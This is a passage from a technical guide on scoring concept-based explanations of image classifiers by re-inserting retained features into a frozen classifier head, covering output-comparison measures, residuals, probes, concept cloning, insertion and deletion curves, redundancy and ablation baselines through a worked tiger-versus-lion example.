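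Comparison with random feature sets shows how hard the test is to pass. In the tiger example, two of the three possible pairs of features still give tiger, so an explanation that names one of them has only matched what a random pair achieves two times out of three. Keeping the class with a single feature is stronger evidence, because only stripes keep it on their own.

With an SAE, the evaluator should draw the random sets from the units active on the image. If an SAE has 24,576 units and perhaps 50 are active, ten units drawn at random from all of them will almost always include no active ones, so any explanation would beat that set.

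The partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues can serve as a second control. At one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, the best of them beat the fully trained SAE by 1.0 per cent on causal editing, which tests interventions on the features. So a good result in an intervention test doesn't show that the network learned those features.

### Finding a set that is sufficient

Re-insertion can score a set of features that an explanation has already chosen, or it can guide the choice. *VisionLogic* (2025) uses it to choose features for the final linear layer. It sorts the features by their contribution to the predicted class, w_{c,j} h_j, and adds them in that order while tracking the margin over every competing class. This produces a compact set that preserves the head's prediction when all other features are zero. The method needs no retraining or gradients.

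When features are re-inserted until the original prediction returns, the number of features needed is informative. Agreement with the original prediction isn't evidence for the set, because the method guarantees it. In the tiger example, stripes contribute 4 to the tiger logit, texture 1 and mane −1, so a rule that stops once tiger has the highest logit would stop after stripes.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) sets a more demanding standard. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that ensures the prediction if left unchanged, where minimal means that no concept can be dropped. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose change is enough to alter the prediction.

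One re-insertion run tests only one setting of the removed features, so it isn't enough to establish that the retained features ensure the prediction. Whether stripes alone ensure "tiger" depends on how far the other features may vary. If mane can only keep its value of 1 or be removed, tiger's margin over lion is 3 or 6, and the classifier predicts "tiger" in both cases. If mane can rise above 2, the classifier can predict "lion" instead.

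The paper also defines a head as monotonic if adding a concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. If the head is monotonic, a set that passes with every other concept absent also passes with any of them present, so a single run covers all the combinations. Without monotonicity, the evaluator would have to test them.

### Comparing the outputs

Step 8 does not specify how to compare two lists of logits. The table shows several measures applied to the tiger picture, with zero as the baseline and "tiger" as the true label.

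| Features kept | Cosine with h | Tiger and lion logits | Margin | Tiger probability | Relative logit error | Change in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 4, 1 | 3 | 0.953 | 0 | 0 |
| Stripes and mane | 0.22 | 3, 0 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Stripes | 0.20 | 4, −2 | 6 | 0.998 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Texture and stripes | 0.995 | 5, −1 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Texture and mane | 0.98 | 0, 3 | −3 | 0.047 | 1 | +3.00 |

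Re-inserting only the stripes and mane features reproduces the original probabilities exactly, although their cosine with h is only 0.22. Re-inserting stripes alone keeps the predicted class but makes the classifier look more certain than it was. Stripes may therefore be enough to explain why the classifier chose tiger, but explaining why it gave lion almost 5 per cent also requires the mane.

The simplest measure is accuracy on the true labels, the share of images for which the class with the highest logit on h_S is correct. However, it compares the prediction from the retained features with the true label rather than with the classifier's original prediction. If the classifier mistakes a tiger for a lion and the prediction from the retained features is tiger, accuracy goes up even though the explanation has failed to reproduce the classifier's decision.

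Agreement with the original prediction avoids this. The ICE paper uses it as one of its two measures:

agreement = (1/N) Σ 1[argmax_k p̂_k = argmax_k p_k]

Here N is the number of images, p and p̂ are the class probabilities before and after re-insertion, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Agreement depends only on whether the most probable class stays the same, so three of the four reduced vectors in the table score 1, even though two of them double the margin.

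The gap can be much larger with many classes. Kumar and Ahuja assigned random importance values to an explanation of a ResNet-50, then predicted the classifier's outputs from it with a weighted sum. The predicted top class was right for 97.5 per cent of images, but 86 per cent of the total probability would have had to move between classes for the predicted probabilities to match the classifier's.

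ICE's other measure is the relative error in the logit of the true class t:

relative logit error = (1/N) Σ |z_t − ẑ_t| / |z_t|

This measure captures changes in size that agreement misses, but it covers only one class. In the table, stripes alone have an error of 0 and stripes and mane together have an error of 0.25, even though stripes and mane together reproduce the probabilities better. Adding a constant to every logit also changes the error, although it does not affect the classifier's decision, and the error becomes very large when the original logit is close to zero.

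The completeness score of ConceptSHAP corrects accuracy for guessing:

completeness = (A_S − a_r) / (A − a_r)

A is the classifier's accuracy on the original features, A_S its accuracy on the rebuilt ones, and a_r the accuracy of random predictions. The correction for chance matters most when there are few classes. If a two-class network's accuracy drops from 95 to 72.5 per cent, it keeps 76 per cent of its accuracy but only half of its advantage over random guessing, so its completeness is 0.5. With a thousand equally common classes, a_r is 0.1 per cent and the correction has little effect. Because the score is based on label accuracy, it also fails to detect changes in the classifier's mistakes.

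The cross-entropy of a prediction is −log p_t, so the change caused by re-insertion is

ΔCE = (1/N) Σ (log p_t − log p̂_t)

Unlike accuracy, it responds to every change in the probability of the true class, but it counts greater confidence in that class as an improvement. Stripes alone score −0.05 in the table, slightly better than the full set of features. In an average over many images, such gains can cancel losses on other images.

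The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence has no such problem because it compares the two sets of probabilities directly:

KL = Σ_k p_k log(p_k / p̂_k)

KL divergence is zero only if every class keeps its probability. It is 0 for stripes and mane, 0.096 for stripes alone, and 2.7 for texture and mane. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) uses it to test SAE reconstructions in a frozen language model. Agreement and KL divergence together seem a better default than label-based measures, since both compare the classifier with itself and KL divergence picks up changes in confidence.

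A set that keeps everything gets a perfect score on all of these measures, so some researchers also reward small sets. Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, define a conciseness-preciseness (CP) score:

CP = retained class probability / retained information

The score's numerator is the class probability after masking divided by the probability before. The denominator compares the masked image with the original, using either the sum of absolute values or the exponential of an entropy that measures how evenly the squared values are spread. The score is defined for masks on pixels, or on coefficients that describe an image's edges and textures at several scales, but not for masks on a network's internal features.

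An evaluator can apply the formula to internal features, but the absolute-value and entropy versions can disagree badly. With absolute values, stripes and mane retain 3 of the original total of 13, or 23 per cent of the "information", and score 4.3. With entropy, they retain 133 per cent and score 0.75, lower than the score of 1 for keeping everything. The original vector has low entropy because it is mostly texture, and removing texture leaves two values that are more evenly spread.

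A bad explanation can also get a high CP score. On 500 ImageNet pictures, Kolek and colleagues found that pixel masks with no smoothness constraint had the highest entropy-based scores. These masks tend to create edges that were not in the picture, and in one example the edges formed an artificial barn. Such inputs are unlike anything in the training data, and the same problem can arise with internal features.

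All of these measures use only the output. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that the usual pixel tests don't check whether a masked image produces its score through the same internal pathway as the original. Re-insertion partly addresses this by fixing the activation at one layer, but the layers after it may still process h_S differently from h. This problem disappears when re-insertion is done at the last layer, because the head is a weighted sum.

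### Is the residual added back?

Most explanations don't rebuild the feature vector h perfectly. If the explanation's units together give ĥ, the residual is r = h − ĥ. The evaluator can run the head on the retained part alone or add r first, and this choice can determine the score.

Suppose a method discovers only the texture concept and misses stripes and mane. The residual of the tiger picture is (0, 2, 1). If we run the head on texture alone, both logits are 1, so the classifier can't distinguish a tiger from a lion. If we add the residual, we recover h exactly and every output measure is perfect, even though the explanation contains nothing that separates the two animals.

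Kumar and Ahuja point out that ICE, MCD and HU-MCD (a later version of MCD) can account fully for the logits only by including residuals that have no interpretation and cannot be shown to the user.

Keeping the residual r still makes sense when measuring the effect of removing one concept, because the comparison should differ only in that concept. Leaving out r as well would mix the effect of the removal with the effect of a poor reconstruction. When testing whether the retained features are sufficient, the evaluator must leave r out. An evaluator who does keep r can run the head on it alone to measure how much of the result it produces without any concepts.

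### An early case: the explainer network of 2018

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks*, used re-insertion well before most of the methods above. They attached a second network, the explainer, to a trained image classifier. The explainer converts the activations of a middle layer into features that each respond to one part of an object, such as an animal's head. A decoder then turns these into features for a later layer of the classifier.

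Object parts alone were not enough to rebuild the classifier's features, so the explainer adds together two tracks, one for object parts and one for textures and whatever else the parts leave out. Training favours the object-part track, which supplied about 80 to 96 per cent of the activation for the VGG networks. The rest works much like a residual that the evaluator adds back.

To measure how much information the explainer lost, the researchers fed its output back into the classifier and compared the error rates. The table gives the results for classifiers that sort pictures into six kinds of animal.

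| Network | Error on original features | Error on explainer's features | Error after training explainer on class labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-M | 6.12% | 6.62% | 5.22% |
| VGG-S | 5.95% | 6.97% | 5.43% |
| VGG-16 | 2.03% | 2.17% | 2.49% |

The error rates in the second column are measured against true labels, so they are weak evidence that few individual predictions changed. For VGG-M, the predictions may differ on as few as 0.5 per cent of the pictures, or on as many as 12.7 per cent if the two sets of errors have no picture in common.

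The last column comes from an explainer trained to classify correctly rather than to reconstruct features accurately. For VGG-M, it made fewer errors than the classifier it was meant to explain. With six equally likely classes, its completeness would be about 1.01. A value above 1 is a warning that the rebuilt features don't reproduce the classifier's behaviour, since here they must give a different answer from the original features on at least 0.9 per cent of the pictures. Zhang and colleagues therefore did not count this version as an explanation. An explainer that learns from labels may itself add class information to the features.

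The results were worse for networks that had to separate one kind of animal from everything else. Averaged over the six animals, VGG-16's error rose from 1.34 to 6.12 per cent and VGG-S's from 2.26 to 10.97 per cent. The paper's conclusion that the explainer loses little information fits the six-way task better than these binary tasks.

The test was also easier than it may seem, because only the classifier's last layer is frozen in the path from the explanation to the prediction. The decoder's two layers started as copies of the classifier's own and were then trained further, and the decoder's output enters the classifier just before the last layer.

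### A frozen head and a new probe

An evaluator can train a new classifier, usually a linear one, on the retained features instead of using the original head. If this classifier, called a probe, performs well, the features contain class information in some form. Re-insertion tests whether the classifier under study can use that information.

Re-inserting features into the frozen head and training a new probe on them can give opposite results. Suppose a method rebuilds the features of every picture with stripes and mane swapped. The tiger becomes (10, 1, 2), and the frozen head classifies it as a lion by a margin of 3. A probe trained on the swapped features would learn swapped weights and make the same predictions as the original classifier, so by that test the explanation would have lost nothing.

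Deshpande proves a general version of this for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. If we rotate or reflect the feature space, a newly fitted regression makes exactly the same predictions, but the frozen network receives a different input.

Deshpande also trained SAEs to preserve what new linear readouts can recover. On the language model GPT-2 small, these SAEs distorted such readouts 10.6 to 11.4 per cent less than ordinary SAEs did, with about the same reconstruction error. They brought no clear benefit when re-inserted into the frozen network. The model's output on natural text was no worse on average, within the tolerance set for the test, but its performance on IOI, a task about identifying the right name in a sentence, was worse.

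In vision, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained probes on SAE activations from the final layer of three image encoders. They compared them with probes trained on the encoders' original features:

| Encoder | ImageNet accuracy, original features | ImageNet accuracy, SAE activations |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.23% | 83.84% |
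| CLIP | 79.67% | 81.85% |
| ResNet | 80.14% | 78.28% |

The gains for DINOv2 and CLIP must come from the SAE making information easier for a linear classifier to use, because the SAE computes its activations only from the encoder's features and so can't add information about the pictures. The SAE has eight times as many units as the encoder has features, which gives the probe many more weights. Olson and colleagues suggest that training the SAE on ImageNet beforehand also made the classes easier to fit, and note that more tuning might have improved the probes on the original features.

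These numbers are good evidence that SAE activations keep the class information. The experiment never used a classifier's original head, so it didn't test how one would respond to the SAE's reconstructions. That test would have been possible for the ResNet, which had been trained to classify ImageNet.

Kůr and colleagues connect the two tests in a single inequality. Their model completeness error describes the best possible new head, their fidelity error describes the frozen head, and L limits how fast the head's output can change with its input:

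model completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The first part holds because the frozen head, combined with the method's way of rebuilding features, is one of the candidates for the best head. The second part is the same kind of guarantee as the safe radius.

The inequality also implies that if the frozen head reproduces the original outputs better than a probe trained for the same purpose, the probe is too simple or badly trained. Probes trained on true labels, like those of Olson and colleagues, don't fit this comparison exactly, because the inequality concerns the classifier's own outputs.

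Some tests, such as ConceptSHAP's, lie between the two. ConceptSHAP keeps the original head frozen, but it also trains a network to turn concept scores into features, and that network could learn to undo the swap of stripes and mane. Its completeness score is therefore closer to a probe's score than you would expect from a test that uses the frozen head.

### Transplanting concepts between images

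Re-insertion usually tests whether an image keeps its own prediction. In *Why Fake?*, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) instead test whether an image takes on another image's prediction when given that image's concepts. They call this concept cloning. Their classifier is a deepfake detector, which labels pictures of faces as real or fake.

Their method finds 16 concepts at a late layer of the detector. For each concept it learns one direction for reading the concept from the features and another for writing it into them. It then splits the features X of an image into two parts:

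X = X_base + Sᵀu

In X_base, every concept is exactly at the threshold between present and absent. The vector u measures how far the image departs from that neutral point along each writing direction, and the rows of Sᵀu's matrix S hold those directions in the paper's notation. For a source image s and a target image t, the test builds

X_new = X_base,s + Sᵀu_t

and runs the rest of the detector on it. The prediction matched the target's in 87.34 per cent of cases.

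We can extend the tiger example by treating texture as the base and giving the tiger picture the lion picture's concepts, (10, 1, 2). If the explanation includes stripes and mane, the new vector equals the lion's, and the prediction changes to lion. If it includes only stripes, the new vector is (10, 1, 1) and both logits are 2, so the incomplete explanation only moves the picture to the decision boundary.

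Cloning has two advantages over setting features to zero. First, the concept values come from a real image, although their combination with another image's base may still be unusual. Second, keeping the base makes the test harder, because any class information left in it belongs to the source and works against the target's prediction, whereas an added residual in a sufficiency test helps the explanation.

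The 87.34 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because there are only two classes. A pair of images with the same prediction would probably agree even if the concepts had no effect. If half the pairs had matching predictions and all of them agreed, the rate among the other half would be about 75 per cent. Vanian and colleagues also considered the cloning results when they chose to use 16 concepts, which may inflate the score somewhat. Cloning along random directions would give a useful comparison.

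In a second experiment, the researchers added or removed selected concepts in images that the detector had misclassified, to correct the prediction. This worked for 99.8 per cent of the images. The result shows that the concepts can control the output, but it is weaker evidence that they explain the original mistakes, because there is only one boundary between the two classes and the researchers chose changes that would push each image across it.

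Cloning also changes all the coefficients at once, so its score describes the whole set of concepts rather than individual concepts. In a separate sensitivity analysis, four of the 16 concepts had a negligible effect on the detector's output, and the cloning score would have been much the same without them.

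## How do insertion and deletion curves score the ranking of features?

Re-inserting a single set of features can't show whether an explanation ranks them correctly, because every ordering of the set gives the same vector h_S. To test the ranking, an evaluator repeats re-insertion with increasingly large sets, starting with the feature the explanation ranks highest. The class scores form a curve, and its average height is the explanation's score.

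### From pixels to concepts

Researchers first used insertion and deletion tests on heatmaps. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) traces the deletion test to Samek and colleagues in 2015 and the insertion test to Petsiuk and colleagues in 2018. The deletion test masks the pixels that the heatmap marks as most important, a few more at each step. If the heatmap is good, the class score should fall quickly. The insertion test starts from a blank image and adds the most important pixels first, and a good heatmap should make the score rise quickly.

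To remove or add a concept, the evaluator uses re-insertion instead of masking pixels. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, but a concept explanation often has only about 25 concepts, so it is practical to run the test one concept at a time.

Let S_k be the k highest-ranked features out of d, let R_k be all the others, and let z_c(S) be the logit of class c when only the features in S are kept. Then

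insertion score = 1/(d+1) × Σ_{k=0…d} z_c(S_k)

deletion score = 1/(d+1) × Σ_{k=0…d} z_c(R_k)

A good ranking has a high insertion score and a low deletion score. In both formulas, the evaluator inserts or deletes the most relevant features first. The evaluator can also start with the least relevant ones, in which case the insertion curve should rise late and the deletion curve should fall late.

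The four tests, insertion and deletion in most-relevant-first or least-relevant-first order, produce only two different curves. Deleting the least relevant features first leaves the most relevant ones in place, so the head receives the same vectors as in most-relevant-first insertion, in the opposite order. The averages of these two tests are equal if the evaluator runs each test to the end and counts both endpoints.

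Deleting the most relevant pixels first and deleting the least relevant first can give different results if the evaluator stops early. Gevaert and colleagues mask at most 15 per cent of the pixels because heavily masked images are unlike the training data (see the next section). With such a limit, the first order tests only the top of the ranking, and the second tests only the bottom.

Logits vary in size from picture to picture, so a few pictures with large logits can dominate an average. A normalised curve avoids this by measuring each step as a fraction of the distance between the empty and full feature vectors:

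normalised score at step k = [z_c(S_k) − z_c(∅)] / [z_c(all) − z_c(∅)]

The normalized insertion curve starts at 0 and ends at 1 for every picture, but it can go below 0 or above 1 in between. It becomes unstable if the full and empty vectors give nearly the same logit.

### The choice of output changes the best ranking

The table shows insertion curves for the tiger picture, with removed features set to zero. Each curve starts with no features and adds one at a time.

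| Order of insertion | Tiger logit | Mean | Margin over lion | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes, texture, mane | 0, 4, 5, 4 | 3.25 | 0, 6, 6, 3 | 3.75 |
| Stripes, mane, texture | 0, 4, 3, 4 | 2.75 | 0, 6, 3, 3 | 3.00 |
| Texture, stripes, mane | 0, 1, 5, 4 | 2.50 | 0, 0, 6, 3 | 2.25 |
| Mane, texture, stripes | 0, −1, 0, 4 | 0.75 | 0, −3, −3, 3 | −0.75 |

The first order scores best on both outputs and the last scores worst. Dividing the logit curves by 4 to normalise them gives 0.81 for the best order and 0.19 for the worst.

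In the first row, adding texture raises the tiger logit from 4 to 5 but leaves the margin at 6, because it raises the lion logit by the same amount. The choice of output can also change which feature should rank first. If texture were 50 instead of 10, it would contribute 5 to the tiger logit, more than the 4 from stripes. An explanation would then need to rank texture first to get the best logit score, although texture doesn't help distinguish a tiger from a lion.

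Gevaert and colleagues point out that the curves in pixel tests can also miss a change in the prediction, because removing pixels may barely change the original class's score but greatly raise another class's score. So in addition to the curve, they record the smallest number of pixels whose removal changes the prediction and the smallest number whose insertion restores it. In the tiger example, both numbers are 1 if stripes come first and 2 if the order is texture, stripes, mane.

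With a linear head, the best order can be worked out without running the test. A feature in position i is present for d + 1 − i of the d + 1 steps, so the insertion score is

b_c + Σ_i [(d+1−i)/(d+1)] × (contribution of the feature in position i)

For three features the weights are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the first row scores 3 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 3.25. Sorting the features from the largest positive contribution to the most negative always gives the highest score. A random order scores, on average, halfway between the curve's endpoints, which is 2 for the tiger logit and 1.5 for the margin. At earlier layers the head is nonlinear, so this weighted sum doesn't apply and the evaluator has to run the test.

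The formula also shows that the insertion score depends on the sign of each contribution. CRAFT's ranking ignores the sign because it uses each concept's total Sobol index, a share of variance that can't be negative. For the margin in the tiger example, the indices are 0.8 for stripes, 0.2 for mane and 0 for texture. This puts mane second even though it lowers the margin, so the insertion score is 3.00 instead of the best possible 3.75. The Sobol ranking correctly places mane above texture by the size of its effect, but the insertion score depends on how much each feature supports the class.

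### Concept deletion in CRAFT and FACE

The deletion test on a CRAFT explanation starts with the concept that has the highest Sobol index. The evaluator sets that concept's coefficient to zero in every image, re-inserts the rebuilt features into the network, and repeats these steps for the concept with the next-highest index.

Insertion and deletion curves can compare two ways of ranking the same concepts, such as Sobol indices and TCAV scores, or two sets of concepts ranked by the same rule. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) used them mainly to compare sets of concepts. They cite the CRAFT paper as evidence that Sobol indices identify important concepts better than TCAV does, and use Sobol indices to rank concepts in their own method.

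FACE changes how the concepts are found. It adds to NMF's reconstruction error a penalty for changing the classifier's predictions:

½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ KL(p ‖ q)

Here UWᵀ is the NMF approximation of the features A. The class probabilities are p on the original features and q on the rebuilt ones, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

The tests on ImageNet used 10,000 correctly classified pictures from ten classes, with 25 concepts per class. Bhusal and colleagues recorded accuracy at each step instead of a logit. Their insertion score is the area under the accuracy curve. Their deletion score is the area *over* it:

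deletion score = 1/(r+1) × Σ_{k=1…r} (accuracy₀ − accuracy_k)

where r is the number of concepts and accuracy₀ is the accuracy before any deletion. A higher value is therefore better, the reverse of the usual deletion score. The table gives the results for ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet50.

| Method | Reconstruction error (lower is better) | KL divergence (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (higher is better) |
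|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.908 | 0.484 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.932 | 0.752 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.969 | 0.891 |

Reconstruction error ranks the three methods in the opposite order to the other three scores. The method whose rebuilt features are closest to the originals preserves the predictions worst, which is evidence from a real classifier that similarity can be misleading.

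The areas are easier to interpret as numbers of concepts. If the accuracy jumped between 0 and 100 per cent in a single step, ICE's scores would mean that it rises when the third concept is inserted and falls when the thirteenth is deleted. For CRAFT, it would rise at the second and fall at about the sixth, and for FACE, it would rise at the first and fall at the third.

Three things other than the ranking affect these scores, the first of which is reconstruction. Deletion starts from the rebuilt features, so if the classifier already does badly on those, removing concepts can't lower its accuracy much further. For the class "train" in COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, CRAFT's rebuilt features kept only 40 per cent accuracy, so its deletion score for that class can't exceed 0.38, however well it ranks the concepts.

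The score also depends on the number of concepts. If the class always disappears at the third deletion, the score is 0.50 with 5 concepts, 0.88 with 25 and 0.94 with 50. Bhusal and colleagues found that scores rose sharply up to 25 concepts and then levelled off, which they took as a sign that more concepts capture the classifier's decisions better. The formula alone would produce a curve of that shape, so scores are comparable only between explanations with the same number of concepts.

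The starting values of the factorisation may matter most. For the class "golf", FACE's deletion score was 0.39 with random starting values and 0.92 with a structured approximation of the features. That difference is larger than the gap between ICE and FACE in the table, but it comes from only one class.

It is also unclear how much the penalty contributes. Bhusal and colleagues report that a small penalty, with λ around 10⁻⁵, improves both insertion and deletion. But in their sweep over λ on ImageNet, the KL divergence was 0.302 at every value tested from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵. At 10⁻²⁵ the penalty is practically absent, so at 10⁻⁵ it seems to have done little to align the predictions. Some of FACE's lead may come from its initialisation or optimiser.

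### Testing a fixed number of concepts

An evaluator can report a few points on a curve instead of averaging over all of it. Keeping only the top k concepts measures sufficiency, and removing them measures comprehensiveness. Reporting these points suits a reader who sees only the top three or five concepts, and makes it easy to add a control with k random concepts.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image on a list of named concepts and then predicts the class from those scores, so the concepts are part of the classifier. The paper's model is built on CLIP, a network that represents images and text in the same space. It scores the image and each class name on the same concepts, multiplies the two scores for each concept, and adds the five largest products to get the class's logit.

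The full model was 81.74 per cent accurate on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The table shows its accuracy after keeping or removing k concepts. The concepts chosen at random come from those that contribute positively to the prediction.

| Test | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep top k | 47.44% | 70.73% | 79.16% | 81.72% |
| Keep k random | 18.34% | 36.15% | 54.91% | 76.42% |
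| Remove top k | 59.91% | 31.62% | 12.87% | 3.86% |
| Remove k random | 74.51% | 62.48% | 47.80% | 22.08% |

The ranking matters, since the top three concepts preserve nearly all of the accuracy, while three random ones preserve about two thirds. Results were similar on CUB, a dataset of bird species, where accuracy was 76.46 per cent for the full model, 72.59 per cent with the top three concepts and 57.24 per cent with three random ones.

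The result for the top five is less informative, because the accuracy could hardly have fallen. The logit is the sum of the five largest products, so keeping only those five concepts leaves the predicted class's logit unchanged and may lower the logits of other classes.

The random controls show that a high sufficiency score may partly reflect the removal of evidence for rival classes. According to Shi and colleagues, a prediction typically draws on about ten candidate concepts, so keeping five at random and removing five at random should both leave roughly half of the evidence for the predicted class. Yet accuracy is 76.42 per cent when five are kept and 22.08 per cent when five are removed. The main difference is that keeping only five concepts also removes the concepts that support other classes. Similarly, when we keep only stripes in the tiger example, the margin rises because the evidence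 for lion is gone.

*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) tests only removal. Its method, EZPC, projects CLIP's image and text features onto thousands of named concepts, so that a class's logit is a sum of one term per concept. The test used 5,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes. Removing the most influential concept changed the prediction for 5.9 per cent of the images. Removing the top ten changed it for 16.9 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent for ten random concepts.

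This control is probably much weaker than the one Shi and colleagues used. EZPC has 4,751 concepts for these classes, and an average image activates 490 of them. If the random concepts came from the whole list, a set of ten would include only about one active concept on average. Drawing random units from an SAE's whole dictionary has the same problem. Ten random active concepts would give a fairer comparison.

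Ozdemir and colleagues also report that the logit falls further as they remove more concepts, and treat this as evidence that the concepts play a causal role. But they compute the new logit by subtracting the removed terms, so the fall equals the sum of those terms by definition. The changes in prediction are better evidence because they also depend on the scores of other classes. However, these changes are still calculated from EZPC's logits, not by changing anything inside CLIP. EZPC's top class matches CLIP's on about 93 per cent of images.

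### When two features carry the same evidence

Insertion and deletion can score the same explanation very differently if some of its features are redundant. Suppose the encoder has two stripe detectors, both with the value 2, and a nonlinear head uses only the larger value. The tiger logit is still 4. As with the classifier that accepts either stripes or orange fur, deleting one detector leaves the logit unchanged, but inserting either one into an empty vector adds the full 4 points.

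Measuring importance by removing one feature at a time would therefore give both detectors an importance of zero, although the classifier depends on stripes, while inserting features one at a time would give each detector full credit.

Redundancy among features also means that insertion and deletion curves give better scores to different rankings. The table uses the tiger logit and the usual convention that a low deletion score is good.

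| Ranking | Insertion curve | Mean | Deletion curve | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, texture, mane | 0, 4, 4, 5, 4 | 3.4 | 4, 4, 0, −1, 0 | 1.4 |
| A, texture, B, mane | 0, 4, 5, 5, 4 | 3.6 | 4, 4, 3, −1, 0 | 2.0 |

The second ranking is better for insertion because, once A is present, B adds nothing and texture adds 1. The first is better for deletion because the logit can't fall far until both detectors are removed. No ranking of these four features is best on both tests, so an explanation tuned to one test may score worse on the other without being less faithful.

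Even when the head is linear, deleting one of two redundant detectors may not change accuracy. If the head added the two detectors' contributions instead of taking the larger value, the margin over lion would be 6 + 6 − 3 = 9. Deleting one detector would lower it to 3, but the prediction would still be tiger. An accuracy curve would be flat at that step, so the evaluator should record the margin as well.

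The ICE results on ImageNet suggest that the concepts are redundant. The scores correspond to three insertions but thirteen deletions, so many different small sets of concepts can probably produce the class. Redundancy would also explain why the three methods' insertion scores are close together, between 0.908 and 0.969, while their deletion scores range from 0.484 to 0.891. If almost any few concepts are enough, insertion can't distinguish a good ranking from a mediocre one. Redundancy is more likely here because all the concepts come from pictures of the class being explained.

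EZPC shows more direct signs of redundancy. Its concept directions have an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.75, so many of them overlap heavily. Removing ten concepts leaves hundreds of active ones, and some of these probably carry much the same evidence as those removed, which may be why 83 per cent of the predictions did not change.

But a gap between insertion and deletion scores can have other causes. Bhusal and colleagues sorted CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, into four classes such as "black hair" and "wearing hat". FACE scored 0.971 on insertion but only 0.635 on deletion. They suggest that with so few classes, a few concepts are enough to restore the prediction, but removing them may not fully disrupt it.

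Another possible cause is the scoring formula. When all the concepts are removed, the head receives a vector of zeros for every picture, so it always predicts the same class. With four equally common classes, that prediction is right for a quarter of the pictures. If the predicted class of those pictures never changes during the test, the deletion score can't exceed 0.72, even when the explanation is perfect. Separate curves for each class would show whether this happened.

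The evaluator can test for redundancy by deleting features in groups. In the example with the two stripe detectors, deleting A or B alone doesn't change the tiger logit, but deleting both lowers it by 4. A joint effect much larger than the sum of the separate effects shows that the features are redundant. Testing every pair is feasible with 25 concepts, which form 300 pairs, but the 490 active concepts of an average EZPC explanation form nearly 120,000. The evaluator would have to select likely pairs first, for example by the cosine between their directions.

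## When does re-insertion give a misleading score?

Insertion, deletion and concept cloning all score the frozen head's output on feature vectors that no real image produced. The score can be too low because the head responds to how unusual the vector is as well as to what is missing from it, or too high because class information reaches the head through the explanation instead of the retained features.

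A linear head mostly avoids the first error, although the baseline value can still distort the result. Re-insertion at earlier layers can affect the rest of the network in ways that are hard to predict.

### What to put in place of a removed feature

The usual baseline values are zero, the feature's mean, its value in another image (resampling), and random noise. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a component. It also lists a less common option, the constant that harms the model's performance least.

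Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these replacements on a single scale. Take two inputs from opposite classes, in which a feature has the values a and a′. Let m be the midpoint of the two values and Δ = a′ − a. Replacing a with v is then a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the feature unchanged, a dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, where it favours neither class, and a dose of −1 gives it the other input's value.

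In the tiger example, the stripes feature has a value of 2 in the tiger picture and 1 in the lion picture, so m = 1.5 and Δ = −1. The table shows the tiger's margin over lion, originally 3, for three baselines.

| Baseline | Dose for stripes | Margin with stripes removed | Margin with only stripes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −3 | −3 | 6 |
| Mean of the two pictures | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Values from the lion picture | −1 | 0 | 0 |

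Removing the stripes feature from a tiger picture changes the prediction to lion only if the baseline is zero. Zero is lower than the feature's value in the lion picture, so this baseline makes the tiger look less striped than the lion. Zero would be neutral only if it were the midpoint between the two classes.

The mean has a different weakness in that it depends on the mix of images. With nine tigers for every lion, the mean for stripes is 1.9 and the dose is 0.8, so the "removed" feature keeps most of its evidence for tiger. With resampling, the dose depends on the donor image, and a donor that is also a tiger may remove nothing, so the evaluator should average over many donors.

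In networks that use ReLU, many features are zero whenever the network doesn't detect the corresponding pattern, so a zero can also count as evidence for or against a class. The lion weight for stripes is −1, so lowering stripes from 2 to 0 raises the lion logit by 2. The head responds as it would to a picture without stripes, which is different from having no information about stripes.

Some explanations can't be set to zero. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) describes a classifier that assigns each segment of a recording to concepts with weights that add up to one, so its deletion test replaces the weights with equal weights or with their training average.

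### How later layers react to the change

Normalisation layers can make an irrelevant feature seem important. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their spread. As a simplified example, suppose the tiger head first rescales every feature vector to the length of the original, 10.25. Removing texture leaves (0, 2, 1), which the head rescales to (0, 9.17, 4.58). The margin rises from 3 to 13.7, although texture favours neither class.

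Batch normalisation, which is common in convolutional networks, subtracts a stored mean. If a channel has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, setting the channel to zero gives the next layer a value five standard deviations below the mean.

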